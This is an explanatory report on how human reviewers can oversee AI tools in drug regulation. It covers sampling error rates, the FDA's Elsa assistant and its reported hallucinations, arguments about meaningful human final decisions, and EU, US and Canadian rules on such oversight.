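**Links to the source** save the reviewer from searching for each fact, and work best if they lead to a passage instead of a whole document. But a valid link doesn't prove that the passage supports the statement. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of language models that assess liver damage from drugs, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. For example, a summary might state that a drug "causes liver failure" and link to a genuine report of one patient who had liver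 failure while taking it. The reviewer has to read the passage and check whether it justifies the claim. In the Roche system, software also compares each citation with the retrieved evidence before the expert sees the draft.

**Highlighting** shows the reviewer where two texts differ. Hakim and colleagues built an interface that marks the drugs and reactions with no match in the other text, so the reviewer can see at once why the guardrail stopped a case.

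**Approving work in small units** lets the reviewer correct an error before the software builds on it. Experts can review the Roche system's reports section by section. If an early section wrongly describes what happens to mice that lack the protein, an expert can correct it before the error affects the overall risk assessment.

A correction can cause new errors. Zheng and colleagues gave the system 12 requests for improvements, and an expert judged each of the 470 sentences it changed. About 73% of the changes were improvements, 22% made no real difference and 5% were harmful, because they introduced an error or removed correct information. When the request was to make sections consistent, 14% of the changes were harmful. A reviewer who asks for a correction should therefore see every sentence that has changed since the last version, including those unrelated to the request.

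### How many outputs to check

When software works well, an agency may want to check only a sample of its outputs. If the software gets a share p of its outputs wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a reviewer checks 300 random outputs and finds no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (the "rule of three"). If the reviewer finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

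Perfect results from small tests are therefore weak evidence. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues tested a language model at GSK on 89 article abstracts. It identified all 25 that contained a reportable adverse event. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 12% of such abstracts. Only seven full articles contained information about pregnancy. For a sample this small, the exact formula is better than the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit of 35% for the miss rate. Glaser and colleagues suggest that companies could reduce full human review of the literature over time, but a test this small doesn't justify that yet.

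The same applies to the guardrail that caught every invented drug name in 20 cases. Even if all 20 had contained an invented name, the guardrail could still miss about 14% of invented names in future cases.

#### Choosing what to sample

The sample has to come from the group where the error could be hidden. To find out how often LEXI misses high-risk dossiers, an agency should sample the dossiers that LEXI marks low-risk. In the study, LEXI marked 25 dossiers low-risk and was wrong about one, so the true error rate among low-risk ratings could plausibly be as high as 20%. To show that this rate is below 1%, assessors would have to rate about 300 such dossiers by hand without finding a mistake, which would take 4,800 hours at 16 hours each. For redaction, the sample should come from the text that the software left visible.

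An agency that reports a 1% error rate should also state whether it means data points or cases. If software makes an error in 1% of data points and each case has about 69 of them, as in the GPT-4 trial, about half of all cases contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. It is also better to draw a sample of 300 data points from many different cases. Just five cases could supply that many, but five similar cases reveal little about unusual ones.

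A clean sample applies only to the software and the kind of documents the agency tested. The agency needs a new sample if the developer changes the model or its instructions, or if reports start arriving about a new type of medicine. Skadden reports an FDA official's warning that an AI tool's output can vary from one query to the next. Approving one summary therefore doesn't show that the software would summarise the same document correctly again.

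#### Errors that the checker can't recognise

The rule of three assumes that the checker notices every error. If a checker notices only 70% of them, 300 clean checks support an upper limit of about 1.4% instead of 1%. If the checker can't recognise a certain kind of error at all, no number of clean checks can show how often it occurs.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes that organisations have human experts monitor these systems by measuring the share of factual errors in sampled outputs. It also lists automated checks, including a second language model that judges the first. Using a second model to check every output is practical, but it may miss the same errors as the first, as often happens with two models that predict mutagenic impurities.

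Human reviewers can't detect every error either. Someone who reads only English can judge whether a translated report is fluent, but not whether the Japanese original mentioned a different drug. Hakim and colleagues therefore had two bilingual experts check the existing English translation of each report against the Japanese. English-speaking reviewers could then compare the software's translation with the checked one.

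## When a person makes the final decision

In this design, software gathers evidence, summarises it or recommends an answer, but nothing takes effect until a named person or a committee decides. How much work they have left depends on what the software does. With a search tool, the assessor still has to read the documents it finds. A summary replaces some of that reading. A recommendation also replaces some of the weighing of the evidence, and the assessor can close the case by agreeing with it.

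A committee doesn't necessarily provide a better check than one person. If all 20 members rely on the same summary and it leaves out a case of liver failure, none of them will know to ask about it unless one of them has read the original file.

### Judging whether a medicine caused a reaction

For each adverse reaction report, someone at the company or the agency has to judge how likely it is that the medicine caused the reaction. Suppose a patient develops liver failure three weeks after starting a diabetes tablet. The assessor considers whether three weeks is a plausible interval, whether hepatitis or a large dose of paracetamol could explain the damage, and whether the liver recovered once the patient stopped taking the tablet. Assessors mostly weigh these facts using their own judgment, without a formula, a method specialists call global introspection. A company's answer helps determine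 whether it must send the report to regulators under the shorter deadlines.

#### What the model supplies

CIOMS describes a drug company's attempt to predict these judgements. The developers first worked with safety physicians on a decision tree called CASCADE, which gives a reason with each answer, for example that the product information lists the reaction and the timing fits. They then used the tree to build a Bayesian network, a model that combines the probabilities of linked facts, and trained it on 50,000 cases that experts had already assessed. A version that learned its structure from the data did worse than the one based on the tree.

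| Question | What the model uses | What an assessor can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the timing fit? | The interval before the reaction, compared with a limited set of clinical trial cases | Knowledge of how the medicine works and how fast it could cause this harm |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took the medicine again? | Information recorded in the case | What else changed in the patient's treatment at the time |
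| Is there another explanation? | Some exclusions based on medical history and other drugs | Whether the patient's illness or another medicine often causes the same symptoms |
| Is the reaction already known? | Whether the product information lists it, and whether databases contain more such reports than expected | Recent evidence that the product information doesn't yet include |

The model had a sensitivity of 90% and a precision of 78% on 20,000 other cases, measured against the experts' judgements. For every 1,000 drug-reaction pairs that the experts considered related, it would find 900, miss 100 and also mark as related about 257 pairs that the experts did not (900 ÷ 0.778 − 900).

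These figures measure agreement with the company's experts, who may have been wrong. The model also uses the opinion of the person who sent the report, so an assessor who considers both that opinion and the model's answer may count the same evidence twice.

The company limited the study to solicited reports because it considered automation less risky for them. It collects these reports through organised programmes instead of waiting for doctors or patients to write in. The study doesn't describe a quality system for supervising the model in routine use. CIOMS infers that the safety expert would remain accountable for the final assessment, because the developers call CASCADE a support tool.

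#### How often experts agree

*Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes the FDA's experience with software that helps its safety reviewers. In one study, three experts used a five-point scale to rate how likely it was that the drug had caused the reaction in each report. The researchers then combined "certain", "probable" and "possible" into one group and "unlikely" and "unassessable" into another. All three experts agreed on 61% of the reports.

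All three experts gave the same answer for 61% of reports. For the other 39%, two agreed and one differed, so only one of the three possible pairs agreed. The average pair therefore agreed on 74% of reports (61% + 39% ÷ 3). If these experts were typical, a different signatory would give a different answer for about one report in four. Even a model that always gave the majority's answer would match an individual expert only 87% of the time, on average (61% + 39% × ⅔).

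When a person makes the final decision on causality, it is clear who is responsible, but another expert might reach a different answer. The software is also hard to grade, because some of its "errors" are in cases where experts would disagree.

#### Why the FDA's reviewers rejected the software

The FDA's models could predict which reports were likely to contain useful information, but they weren't accurate enough to use without expert review. The developers suggested two ways of fitting the models into the reviewers' work.

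The software could list the reports most likely to show a causal link first. Reviewers saw little benefit in this, because they would still have to assess every report in the series, and that assessment takes the most time. The software could instead separate reports with enough information to assess from those without. This would save time, but the reviewers worried that they would miss an important report if the software misclassified it. They asked to see the components of the algorithm as well as its final answer.

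They were much happier with software that finds duplicate reports, which Ball and colleagues attribute partly to how easy its results are to check. A reviewer can put two reports side by side and see whether they describe the same patient. To check a judgement about causality properly, the reviewer has to do the whole assessment, which means reading the report, considering other explanations and reaching a judgement. If the assessment and a proper check each take 30 minutes, the recommendation saves no time, and an assessor who signs after five minutes has saved time by not examining most of the case.

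Missing a case can matter a great deal, because a few reports are sometimes enough to conclude that a drug causes harm. After only a few cases, experts concluded that natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, could cause a brain infection. They based this on the fact that the infection was very rare, the drug could plausibly weaken the immune system, and the patients carried the infectious agent. A filter that discarded one or two of these reports could have delayed the conclusion.

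The reviewers' scepticism concerned older software, and current language models can read free text much better. Ball and colleagues argue that the underlying difficulty remains because nobody has fully written down how experts reach these judgements, so developers have no agreed reasoning to test a model against. *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* recommends automating routine, well-specified steps and using expert review when a task moves from recognising patterns to making judgements.

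### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA's assistant, Elsa, handles a much wider range of tasks than the causality models. Staff use it to read, write and summarise documents, and its answers can inform their decisions.

#### Launch and early complaints

The FDA announced its AI tool Elsa on 2 June 2025, almost a month ahead of schedule. Two days later, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others had seen it give wrong answers.

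In July, CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees. According to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*, three had found Elsa helpful for tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it invented studies or described real ones wrongly. One employee told CNN that staff couldn't rely on any answer they had no time to check. NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025) reported that Elsa also couldn't access many of the documents staff needed. Jeremy Walsh, then the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate and said many other language models could too.

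A few anonymous accounts can't establish an error rate, and they concern the first version, but Walsh's reply confirms that the problem was real. Reviewers can catch an invented study more easily than a misrepresented one, because they won't find the invented study when they search for it. To notice that a real study has been misrepresented, they have to read it.

#### Version 4.0 and HALO

In May 2026, the FDA introduced Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO, which combines more than 40 sources of applications, submissions and other data. New functions include document generation, data analysis, web search and custom agents, which are versions of the software that staff set up for particular tasks (FDA, 2026). The agency has begun to connect the two systems so that employees can query its data without uploading documents into each chat.

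Letting Elsa select the files responds to the complaint about missing documents, and answers based on real files should contain fewer invented studies. But a reviewer who uploads five study reports knows which five the summary covers. If Elsa selects the files, the reviewer also has to find out whether it missed a sixth. Officials say the system can trace answers to their sources, which helps a reviewer check the files it used but not find those it overlooked.

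According to the same announcement, staff take part at every stage, so that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Verifying "output implementation" could mean that an expert checks every answer, or only that an expert decides how to use it.

#### Whether staff have time to verify everything

Checking every reference takes a lot of time. Suppose Elsa writes a summary with 40 references and a reviewer needs five minutes to compare each with its source. Checking all of them would take three hours and 20 minutes. If one reference is wrong and the reviewer checks only ten at random, the chance of finding the error is 25%.

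The number of people who need to do such checks has grown quickly. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* gives Walsh's estimate that about 1% of staff regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and more than 80% did by the 2026 trial-monitoring announcement. This increase shows that staff find these tools useful or feel they should use them, but not that the answers are right. In early pilots, administrative tasks that had taken ten days took 20 minutes, though it is unclear whether that included a check.

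The FDA is short of staff. Bilodeau (2026) reported in November, in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, that the agency was still recovering from the previous year's layoffs and early retirements. A lawyer who advises companies told her that the shortages were unlikely to end soon.

Fewer staff don't necessarily mean less checking, because the software also saves time. FDA officials estimated that employees used to spend about half their time gathering information, as Skadden reports. Suppose ten reviewers each handle one file a week, with 20 hours for gathering and 20 for judging. Two of them leave, so the other eight have 32 hours for each of the ten files:

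| | Gathering | Left for judging and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers, no software | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Eight reviewers, no software | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| Eight reviewers with software | 5 hours | 27 hours |

In this invented example, the reviewers with software are better off than the original ten if they can check its work in less than seven hours per file. If managers use the saved time to give each reviewer more files, the advantage disappears. The FDA's statement that experts verify everything would be more convincing if the agency published how long the checks take and how many errors the experts find.

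#### Independent evaluation

No independent evaluation of Elsa's accuracy seems to have appeared by late 2026. The FDA has its own test system, REN Bench, which compares language models' outputs with FDA datasets, but doesn't appear to have published the results.

Two outside reviews cover AI governance and planning, but neither tests whether a reviewer can rely on an Elsa summary. In July 2026, the inspector general of the health department, which includes the FDA, opened an audit of how the whole department governs AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS OIG launches audit of department's AI governance framework*. In November, GAO's *Strategic Plan*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the FDA's plans for its computer systems fully met six of eight good practices. The FDA couldn't show that it used its own performance measures to manage one of the five large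 investments GAO examined.

### The argument for a human final decision

The FDA's statement about Elsa reflects a common argument for leaving the last step to a person. It has three premises:

1. Someone must answer for the decision.
2. The person who signs has examined the matter.
3. The examination can change the outcome.

If all three are true, patients have someone who is responsible for the decision and who might catch an error. If only the first is true, the signature identifies who is to blame for a harmful decision but does nothing to prevent it.

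#### Someone must answer for the decision

Gregory and Austin (2025), in *Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Pharmacy Practice*, interviewed 12 people from bodies that license pharmacists in Canada and the United States. These bodies supervise professionals and don't approve medicines, but they too must decide whom to hold responsible when software contributes to an error.

All 12 agreed that they could regulate people but not machines. They saw grounds to investigate a pharmacist who could have checked or overridden the software and didn't. If the software allowed no override, they saw no grounds to act, whatever happened to the patient. They thought such cases were for courts, governments or the bodies that set standards for manufacturers.

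For these regulators, accountability depends on a human decision, so a pharmacy can put a task beyond the licensing body's reach by automating it completely. The interviewees recognised this gap. Gregory and Austin recruited them through professional contacts and recommendations, so other regulators may see the matter differently.

An organisation can also be held responsible for a decision. In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. When investigators found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives reportedly said they hadn't known about the requirements because the AI hadn't flagged them. The agency still held the company responsible, as Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* explains.

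The need for accountability doesn't by itself show that a person must decide every case. Naming a signatory makes responsibility easier to trace and may make that person more careful. But it is unfair to blame someone who had no realistic way of finding the error. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how people can be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Gregory and Austin have a related worry about the interviewees' preference for voluntary guidance, which leaves much of the responsibility with individual pharmacists.

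#### The person who signs has examined the matter

A person can read an entire summary without having examined the matter, because the software selected what the summary contains. If ten facts are essential to a decision and the software includes each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, about 18% of summaries will lack at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Checking the summary's statements against their sources won't reveal these omissions.

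A summary can also include every study and still give the wrong impression of them. Steven Musser, an FDA official, warned that AI doesn't judge the quality of scientific evidence. In his example, reported by Skadden, a tool states that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three didn't. If the three were large and careful while the 100 repeated the same weak method, the count would mislead the assessor. To discover this, the assessor has to check the studies' methods, which takes some of the time the summary was meant to save.

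Software can also remove whole cases before the assessor starts. CIOMS describes a study of galcanezumab, a migraine drug, that tried to identify false safety signals automatically. The method looked for other medicines in each report and checked whether their product information listed the same reaction. Excluding reports with such an alternative explanation left an estimated 15% to 26% fewer galcanezumab cases for manual review, depending on the comparison drug. But another possible cause doesn't prove that galcanezumab was harmless in that patient. The study's medical experts checked the results by hand, and the method still needs validation. If an agency used it without such checks, its assessors would examine only the remaining cases.

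Pharmacists may face a similar problem when software screens prescriptions and suppresses alerts it rates as low-risk. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on pharmacy practice, warns that people may take the absence of an alert as confirmation that a prescription is correct. An assessor could likewise take a summary without warnings as evidence that the dossier has no problems.

Repeated use may weaken the examination further. Gregory and Austin warn that professionals who rely on software can lose the skill to judge its answers, until their oversight is "merely theatrical". FDA reviewers who no longer gather evidence themselves might also become less familiar with what a complete file looks like. That is a guess, but an agency could guard against it by having reviewers prepare some files without AI. This practice would also help when the system fails. The interviewed regulators wanted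 pharmacies to have a backup for such failures.

For a person to truly make the final decision, the signatory needs to see evidence beyond the AI system's summary. An agency could require the signatory to read certain source documents in full, such as the main trial report and every report of a death. Blind audits would show how often the summaries leave out something essential.

#### The examination can change the outcome

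Experts sometimes overrule software. In the FDA's later study of impurities that might damage DNA, they changed 26% of the software's default predictions. They had relevant knowledge, access to the evidence and the authority to reach a different conclusion. A reviewer who lacks any of these may examine a case but be unable to change its outcome.

A high acceptance rate can be a warning sign. By the FDA's figures on causality, a model that always gave the majority's answer would match an individual expert 87% of the time. If assessors see the model's recommendations before making their own judgement and accept 98% of them on similar reports, the recommendations are probably influencing their answers. This might be harmless if assessors are only settling borderline cases in the model's favour, but the agency still can't count each signature as an independent judgement.

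In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that most people can't perform the oversight these policies require. They may defer to wrong recommendations or override correct ones. Green also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's supplier can then shift the blame to that person.

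Green proposes that institutions should be mainly responsible for oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after approval. Before using Elsa for a particular kind of summary, the FDA would have to show that reviewers catch Elsa's errors in such summaries, instead of asserting that they verify everything.

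An example from clinical care supports part of Green's case. The US Department of Veterans Affairs gave health staff two general-purpose chat tools, and its inspector general reviewed their use between October 2025 and February 2026. Of 135 prompts that staff shared, 79 were clinical, including 56 for drafting clinical notes. According to TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*, the department hadn't classified the tools as high-impact, a classification that would have required steps such as testing before use. Its officials instead emphasised "user-level responsibility".

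FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that, according to the inspector general, the department had no way to detect patterns of error or to identify afterwards which records were written with AI. A doctor who corrects an invented detail protects that patient, but if nobody collects the corrections, the department doesn't learn that the tool keeps making the same kind of mistake. The department accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which include monitoring AI risks through its existing patient safety programmes.

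*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) offers one reply to Green, pointing out that people in automated systems have other jobs besides correcting errors. They can give reasons for a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the person affected with respect. A company whose application is refused, for example, needs someone at the agency who can explain and reconsider the decision. A reviewer who rarely catches errors might still be useful in these ways, but the organisation should be clear about which job it expects the reviewer to do.

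Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that human overseers can be incompetent or biased, and proposes designing institutions to account for this. Agencies could require overseers to justify their decisions or to decide collectively. This would keep the human reviewer but rely less on any one person's judgement. Collective decisions work best if the group's members don't all depend on the same summary.

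Green's proposal could also be slow. Elsa went from version 1.0 to 4.0 in 11 months, so a full public review of each version might take longer than that version stayed in use. The agency could instead seek approval for each use, such as summarising adverse reaction reports, and set a minimum accuracy that every new version must meet. Some of the evidence would be hard to publish because it contains trade secrets or patient data, though the agency could publish error rates without revealing either.

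Institutional approval also can't replace the examination of individual cases, since even very accurate software can mishandle the first report of a new harm. In the natalizumab cases, someone had to recognise that a few unusual reports belonged together. Green's proposal doesn't rule out such a reviewer, but it would require the agency to show that the reviewer has the time and information to notice such a connection.

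## What law and guidance require of the reviewer

Medicines agencies in the EU have to follow data protection law and the AI Act, as companies do. Most of the detailed guidance on AI in medicines is for companies, and much of it is advice.

| Text | Status | Who has to follow it, or is advised to | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Law | Companies and national agencies that make decisions about individuals | Judge the case and change the decision |
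| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but the duties don't apply yet | Developers of high-risk systems | Understand, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system |
| EMA's reflection paper (2024) | Advice | Companies | Correct AI-written product information before submission |
| EMA and FDA principles (2026) | Advice | Companies and regulators | Nothing specific |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Mandatory government policy | Canadian federal departments | Make the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
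| EU GMP Annex 22 | Draft guidance | Manufacturers | Work consistently and keep records, if the model has had less testing |

### GDPR Article 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to certain decisions made by software alone. As van Kolfschooten explains, Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met:

1. There is a decision.
2. The decision is based solely on automated processing of personal data.
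3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a public-interest ground, and suitable safeguards in either case.

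Most decisions in medicines regulation concern products and companies. A company can't use Article 22 of the GDPR to challenge a rejection of its dossier by software, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The article could matter when an agency decides whether a particular patient may receive an unauthorised medicine. EMA, as an EU body, follows a separate data protection regulation with a very similar rule.

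#### When human involvement is meaningful

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, holds that human involvement must be meaningful for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The person involved must be competent to judge the case and have the authority to change the decision. This is stricter than a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid the article by having someone click a button. An employee who has to forward every refusal doesn't meet the Board's standard. It is also doubtful that a reviewer who may change any decision but has only 72 seconds for each one meets it.

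A human decision at the end may not be enough either. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German company that calculated credit scores for banks. The banks decided whether to grant each loan, but they almost always refused when the score was low. The court held that the score itself could be a "decision" under Article 22.

If an agency's staff almost always followed a program's score when deciding on patients' access to medicines, a court might apply the same reasoning. The ruling doesn't set a percentage. To defend its process, the agency would need evidence that staff had examined the cases, such as records of the documents they opened and their reasons for agreeing with the score.

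Van Kolfschooten thinks courts will probably have to decide case by case whether a professional's involvement is meaningful. SCHUFA gives little guidance on this, because nobody disputed that the company had calculated the scores automatically.

### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person responsible for oversight must be able to:

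- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that builds such a system for its own use must also meet the Act's duties for developers.

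These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them. The software company IntuitionLabs gives the latest dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

#### Are an agency's own tools high-risk?

Most AI systems used in medicines regulation don't appear to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex I covers products such as medical devices, but not medicines. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the triage of emergency patients, but not assessing medicine dossiers or sorting adverse reaction reports. An agency may call its software "triage", but putting reports in order is different from deciding which emergency patient a doctor sees first.

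An agency can still have a high-risk system. Software that ranks its job applicants would probably count. Software that decides whether an individual patient can receive an unauthorised medicine might also count, because Annex III includes some decisions by public authorities about access to essential services, including healthcare.

Regulators were still working out the amendment's consequences in mid-2026. According to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting, the group that coordinates the agencies' work on data and AI asked Commission officials to explain what the Digital Omnibus could mean for medicines regulation.

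Article 4 of the Act requires organisations to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, whether or not the system is high-risk. EMA lists this AI literacy rule among the first parts of the Act to apply in 2025. EMA has introduced training across the European network to help agencies comply (EMA, 2026). For most reviewers at an agency, this duty is more immediate than Article 14, but it doesn't set the number of outputs they must check.

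### Advice from EMA and the FDA

EMA's committees for human and veterinary medicines adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. EMA says the paper offers companies considerations based on the agency's experience so far, and that they should read it together with EU law. The paper creates no new legal duties and doesn't govern the agency's own tools.

The paper recommends close human supervision when companies use AI to draft or translate product information. Someone should make sure that the text is correct before the company submits it. The paper allows more flexibility in pharmacovigilance, where models may continue to learn from new reports while they classify them and grade their severity. The company remains responsible for validating the model, monitoring its performance and documenting both.

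EMA has separate guiding principles for regulators' staff who use large language models. They advise staff to be careful about what they enter into the models and to cross-check the output. These principles are also advisory, and they cover only language models, so they don't apply to every classifier an agency might use.

#### The ten principles of January 2026

EMA and the FDA jointly published ten principles for AI in the development and monitoring of medicines in January 2026. Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, a Polish article, explains that they are a general framework for manufacturers, applicants and regulators, and aren't binding. Their subjects are:

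1. human-centred design
2. a risk-based approach
3. compliance with standards
4. a clear context of use
5. expertise from several fields
6. data governance and documentation
7. good practice in designing and developing models
8. risk-based assessment of performance
9. management over the system's life cycle
10. clear, essential information

The principles leave most practical questions open. A company that uses AI to code adverse reaction reports can infer from them that it should check riskier outputs more carefully, but it cannot tell whether a person has to approve every code.

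At a meeting in February 2026, companies asked regulators for templates, checklists and examples. The regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because much depends on context, and that companies remain responsible for complying with the law (EMA 2026, meeting notes).

EMA is writing more specific advice on pharmacovigilance as a set of questions and answers, so that it can add new ones as experience grows. It plans to consult the public in spring 2027. Early results from an EMA survey on what to include showed that regulators and companies considered human oversight the most critical topic.

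### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, links the amount of human involvement to the possible effects of a decision. It is a policy of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees how the government is run. Federal departments must follow it, including Health Canada, which regulates medicines, but it doesn't bind companies.

The directive covers software that helps officials make a decision as well as software that replaces them. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which gives the system a level from I to IV:

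| Level | Likely effects | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | The software may decide without a person taking part directly |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The same as level I |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | People must intervene at defined points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | The same as level III |

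The effects include those on people's health, rights and economic interests. The levels therefore resemble C, the harm from an error, in the formula for the review threshold. But the formula also includes e, the chance of an error, so it can justify automating a case with serious consequences if the software is very unlikely to be wrong. The directive, however, requires a person to make the final decision in every level III case, including the easy ones.

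This is simple to apply and doesn't require the department to estimate probabilities it may not know. But reviewers spend time on easy cases that they could have spent on doubtful ones.

### Draft Annex 22 for manufacturing

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems in Annex 11. The trade magazine European Pharmaceutical Review notes that this annex was last substantially updated in 2011, so it was not written with machine learning in mind. A new Annex 22 would deal specifically with AI.

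EU regulators drafted the annex with PIC/S, an international association of inspectorates, and consulted the public between July and October 2025. They received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final version by the end of the year, but by June it had moved the date to early 2027. The annex was still a draft in November 2026.

Annex 22 will be guidance even after it is adopted. IntuitionLabs (2026) explains that manufacturers' binding duties come from EU legislation, which the guide and its annexes interpret. The annex still isn't optional in practice, because inspectors use the guide when they assess factories. It covers AI in manufacturing, not software that an agency uses to read dossiers or reports.

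#### Which models a manufacturer may use

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic models.

A static model doesn't learn while it is in use. Suppose a camera system that looks for cracked vials adjusted itself every time an inspector corrected it. After a few weeks, it would no longer be the model that the manufacturer had tested, and it might have become worse. The draft therefore doesn't allow models that keep learning to be used in critical applications. A manufacturer can still retrain a static model, but has to document the change and either test the model again or justify not doing so.

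The draft excludes models that aren't deterministic, meaning that they might give different outputs for the same input. It states that manufacturers shouldn't use generative AI or large language models for critical work, but may use them for other tasks if qualified staff make sure the outputs are suitable.

The draft annex could change before adoption. Comments on it suggested support for allowing generative AI in manufacturing, so EMA held a workshop with AI experts on 30 June and 1 July 2026. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's workshop announcement, lists questions including how much human oversight manufacturers would still need if they used guardrails, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards. The draft is stricter than EMA's advice on pharmacovigilance, where the agency's 2024 reflection paper already accepts models that keep learning.

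#### Less testing in return for more review

Under the draft, a manufacturer can test a model less thoroughly if a person uses its output to make the decision. The manufacturer must then describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and performance as it would for any manual process, and keep records. The person may need to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

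An invented example shows why monitoring the reviewer matters. A model finds 80% of cracked vials, and a reviewer who looks at every image finds three-quarters of the ones the model misses, so together they find 95%. If the reviewer gets tired and finds only half of the ones the model misses, the total falls to 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors find 95% of cracked vials, the manufacturer can't accept a faster model that finds only 90%. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its staff do the job now, which it may never have done. The draft doesn't specify whether a model that works with a reviewer has to meet this standard alone or with the reviewer's help.

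Other provisions deal with the testing itself:

- Test data should cover common and rare cases, including relevant subgroups such as different factories or types of defect.
- Several experts, laboratory tests or validated equipment may be needed to confirm that the labels are correct.
- People who have seen the test data shouldn't help train the model. If a small organisation can't avoid this, they should work together with a colleague who hasn't seen the data.
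- Where applicable, the system should record which features led to a result, and someone should check that these features are relevant. For example, a model might reject vials because of the lighting instead of the cracks.
- When the model has very low confidence in a result, the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided", so that a person can take over.

#### An error that reviewers approved

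In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client that used AI to rate the severity of deviations from its approved manufacturing process. The quality team approved every rating, and each one looked reasonable.

When Bhandari and the client compared several months of ratings, they noticed that the model had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low. Some should have been rated high-risk. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site packaged medicines, and it gave lower ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

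Approving each output didn't reveal this pattern, but two other provisions of the draft might have. If the client had treated the packaging site as a subgroup, the draft would have required test data from that site before the client used the model. Regular checks that new inputs still resembled those the model was built for could also have revealed the problem. After the discovery, the client began requiring a formal assessment before using the tool at any site whose data the model hadn't been trained on.

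#### Binding rules in the United States

US manufacturers already have a binding duty to review some AI output. In its April 2026 warning letter to the company that had relied on AI for its manufacturing documents, the FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which requires a manufacturer's quality unit to approve or reject procedures and specifications. The agency told the company that an authorised person in that unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent.

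National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the letter doesn't explain how thorough this review has to be. It is unclear whether staff could check reliable software less carefully, and they have little reason to try because the FDA might hold them responsible for an error. The EU draft is more flexible, because the need to review every output depends on the process and on how well the manufacturer has tested the model.

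### The EU reform and the proposed Biotech Act

The EU's pharmaceutical reform doesn't yet impose any duties on reviewers, since most of it applies only from December 2028. It is unclear whether the reform contains rules on regulators' own use of AI. If it does, they are most likely in the new regulation on authorisation procedures and the EMA.

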